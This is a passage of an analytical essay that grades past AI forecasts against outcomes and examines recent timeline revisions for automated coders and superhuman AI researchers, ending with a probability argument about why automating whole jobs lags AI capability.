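Todd went back over 18 months of forecasts and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Some of the forecasts he checked concern what AI can do, and others concern how much people use it or what effect it has:

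| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
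| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Forecasters made their biggest errors on tests of AI ability. Todd attributes some of his own errors to misreading how benchmark scores rise. At low scores, steady progress multiplies the score, so going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20 percent. Anyone who draws a straight line through the early scores will guess far too low. The forecasters were closer on AI use, though they still underestimated it, and they correctly predicted that the economy would carry on much as before.

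Optimists have done worse in other records. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failures were about work: that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90 percent of code, and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site chooses high-profile predictions, which are more likely to be wrong, and five is a tiny sample. But the results show the same pattern as Todd's figures, in which AI's abilities arrived early and changes at work arrived late.

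The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its creators, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario described, and later revised the figure to about 75 percent. Todd still ranks it among the most accurate forecasts, because others predicted progress that was too slow.

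### Where the forecasts stand now

The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, has changed its dates several times this year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough at programming that an AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for that work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their forecasts in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

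Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would choose such an AI, with no human researchers, over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything, and so able to automate all white-collar work.

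METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest single reason. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of reaching that level by November. They then tried several simple projections, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their more detailed model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027.

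These methods share evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. One extends the speed-ups that AI company staff report, another extends Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI does, and others depend on METR's estimate, which comes from Anthropic's data. The starting figure also depends on which developers are included. METR found an acceleration of 1.4 with all of them included. If that figure is right and AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, AI's contribution is only about 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so a contribution of 1.3 would have given little reason for a sharp revision. However, METR's team saw the redacted evidence and preferred the higher figure, which is some evidence for it.

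Some of the projections also assume that AI has better research taste than direct tests have found. In the median run of the detailed model, AI has the research taste of a typical researcher by September 2026. In one direct test, however, Fable 5 agreed with safety researchers about proposals only slightly more often than chance. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better than those outsiders have tested, but nobody outside the company can currently measure by how much.

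The forecast that AI will be "able to automate all white-collar work" could be exactly right without any hospital, court or consultancy having done so. Todd expects 12 percent of work tasks to involve AI by 2027, roughly twice the share at the end of 2025. If he means the end of 2027 and the share keeps doubling every two years, it will reach about half of all tasks in 2031, and a person may still check every one of them. Better AI or competition from new firms could speed this up. The two forecasts are still compatible, because one concerns what AI will be able to do and the other how much people will use it.

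### Two years or twenty

A job is fully automated only when its last bottleneck falls, so a date for one obstacle can be a misleading date for the job. Suppose four obstacles remain and each has an even chance of falling by 2030. If they fall independently, the chance that all four are gone by then is

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

If the four obstacles were independent, each would need an 84 percent chance of being removed to give even odds of automating the whole job. But they are partly linked. Better judgement would improve a model's questions and make its checks on its own drafts more reliable, so progress in the laboratory could remove several obstacles at once. If each obstacle had a 50 percent chance of being removed and all four were always removed together, the chance for the whole job would also be 50 percent.

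Technical and legal limits are the least closely linked. Better models and better records could remove nearly all the remaining obstacles to automating market reports, plausibly within a few years. Letting AI sign an audit would also require a change in the law. If that change has a 10 percent chance of happening by 2030, the chance of fully automated audits by then can't be higher than 10 percent, even if AI can do all of an auditor's work in 2027.
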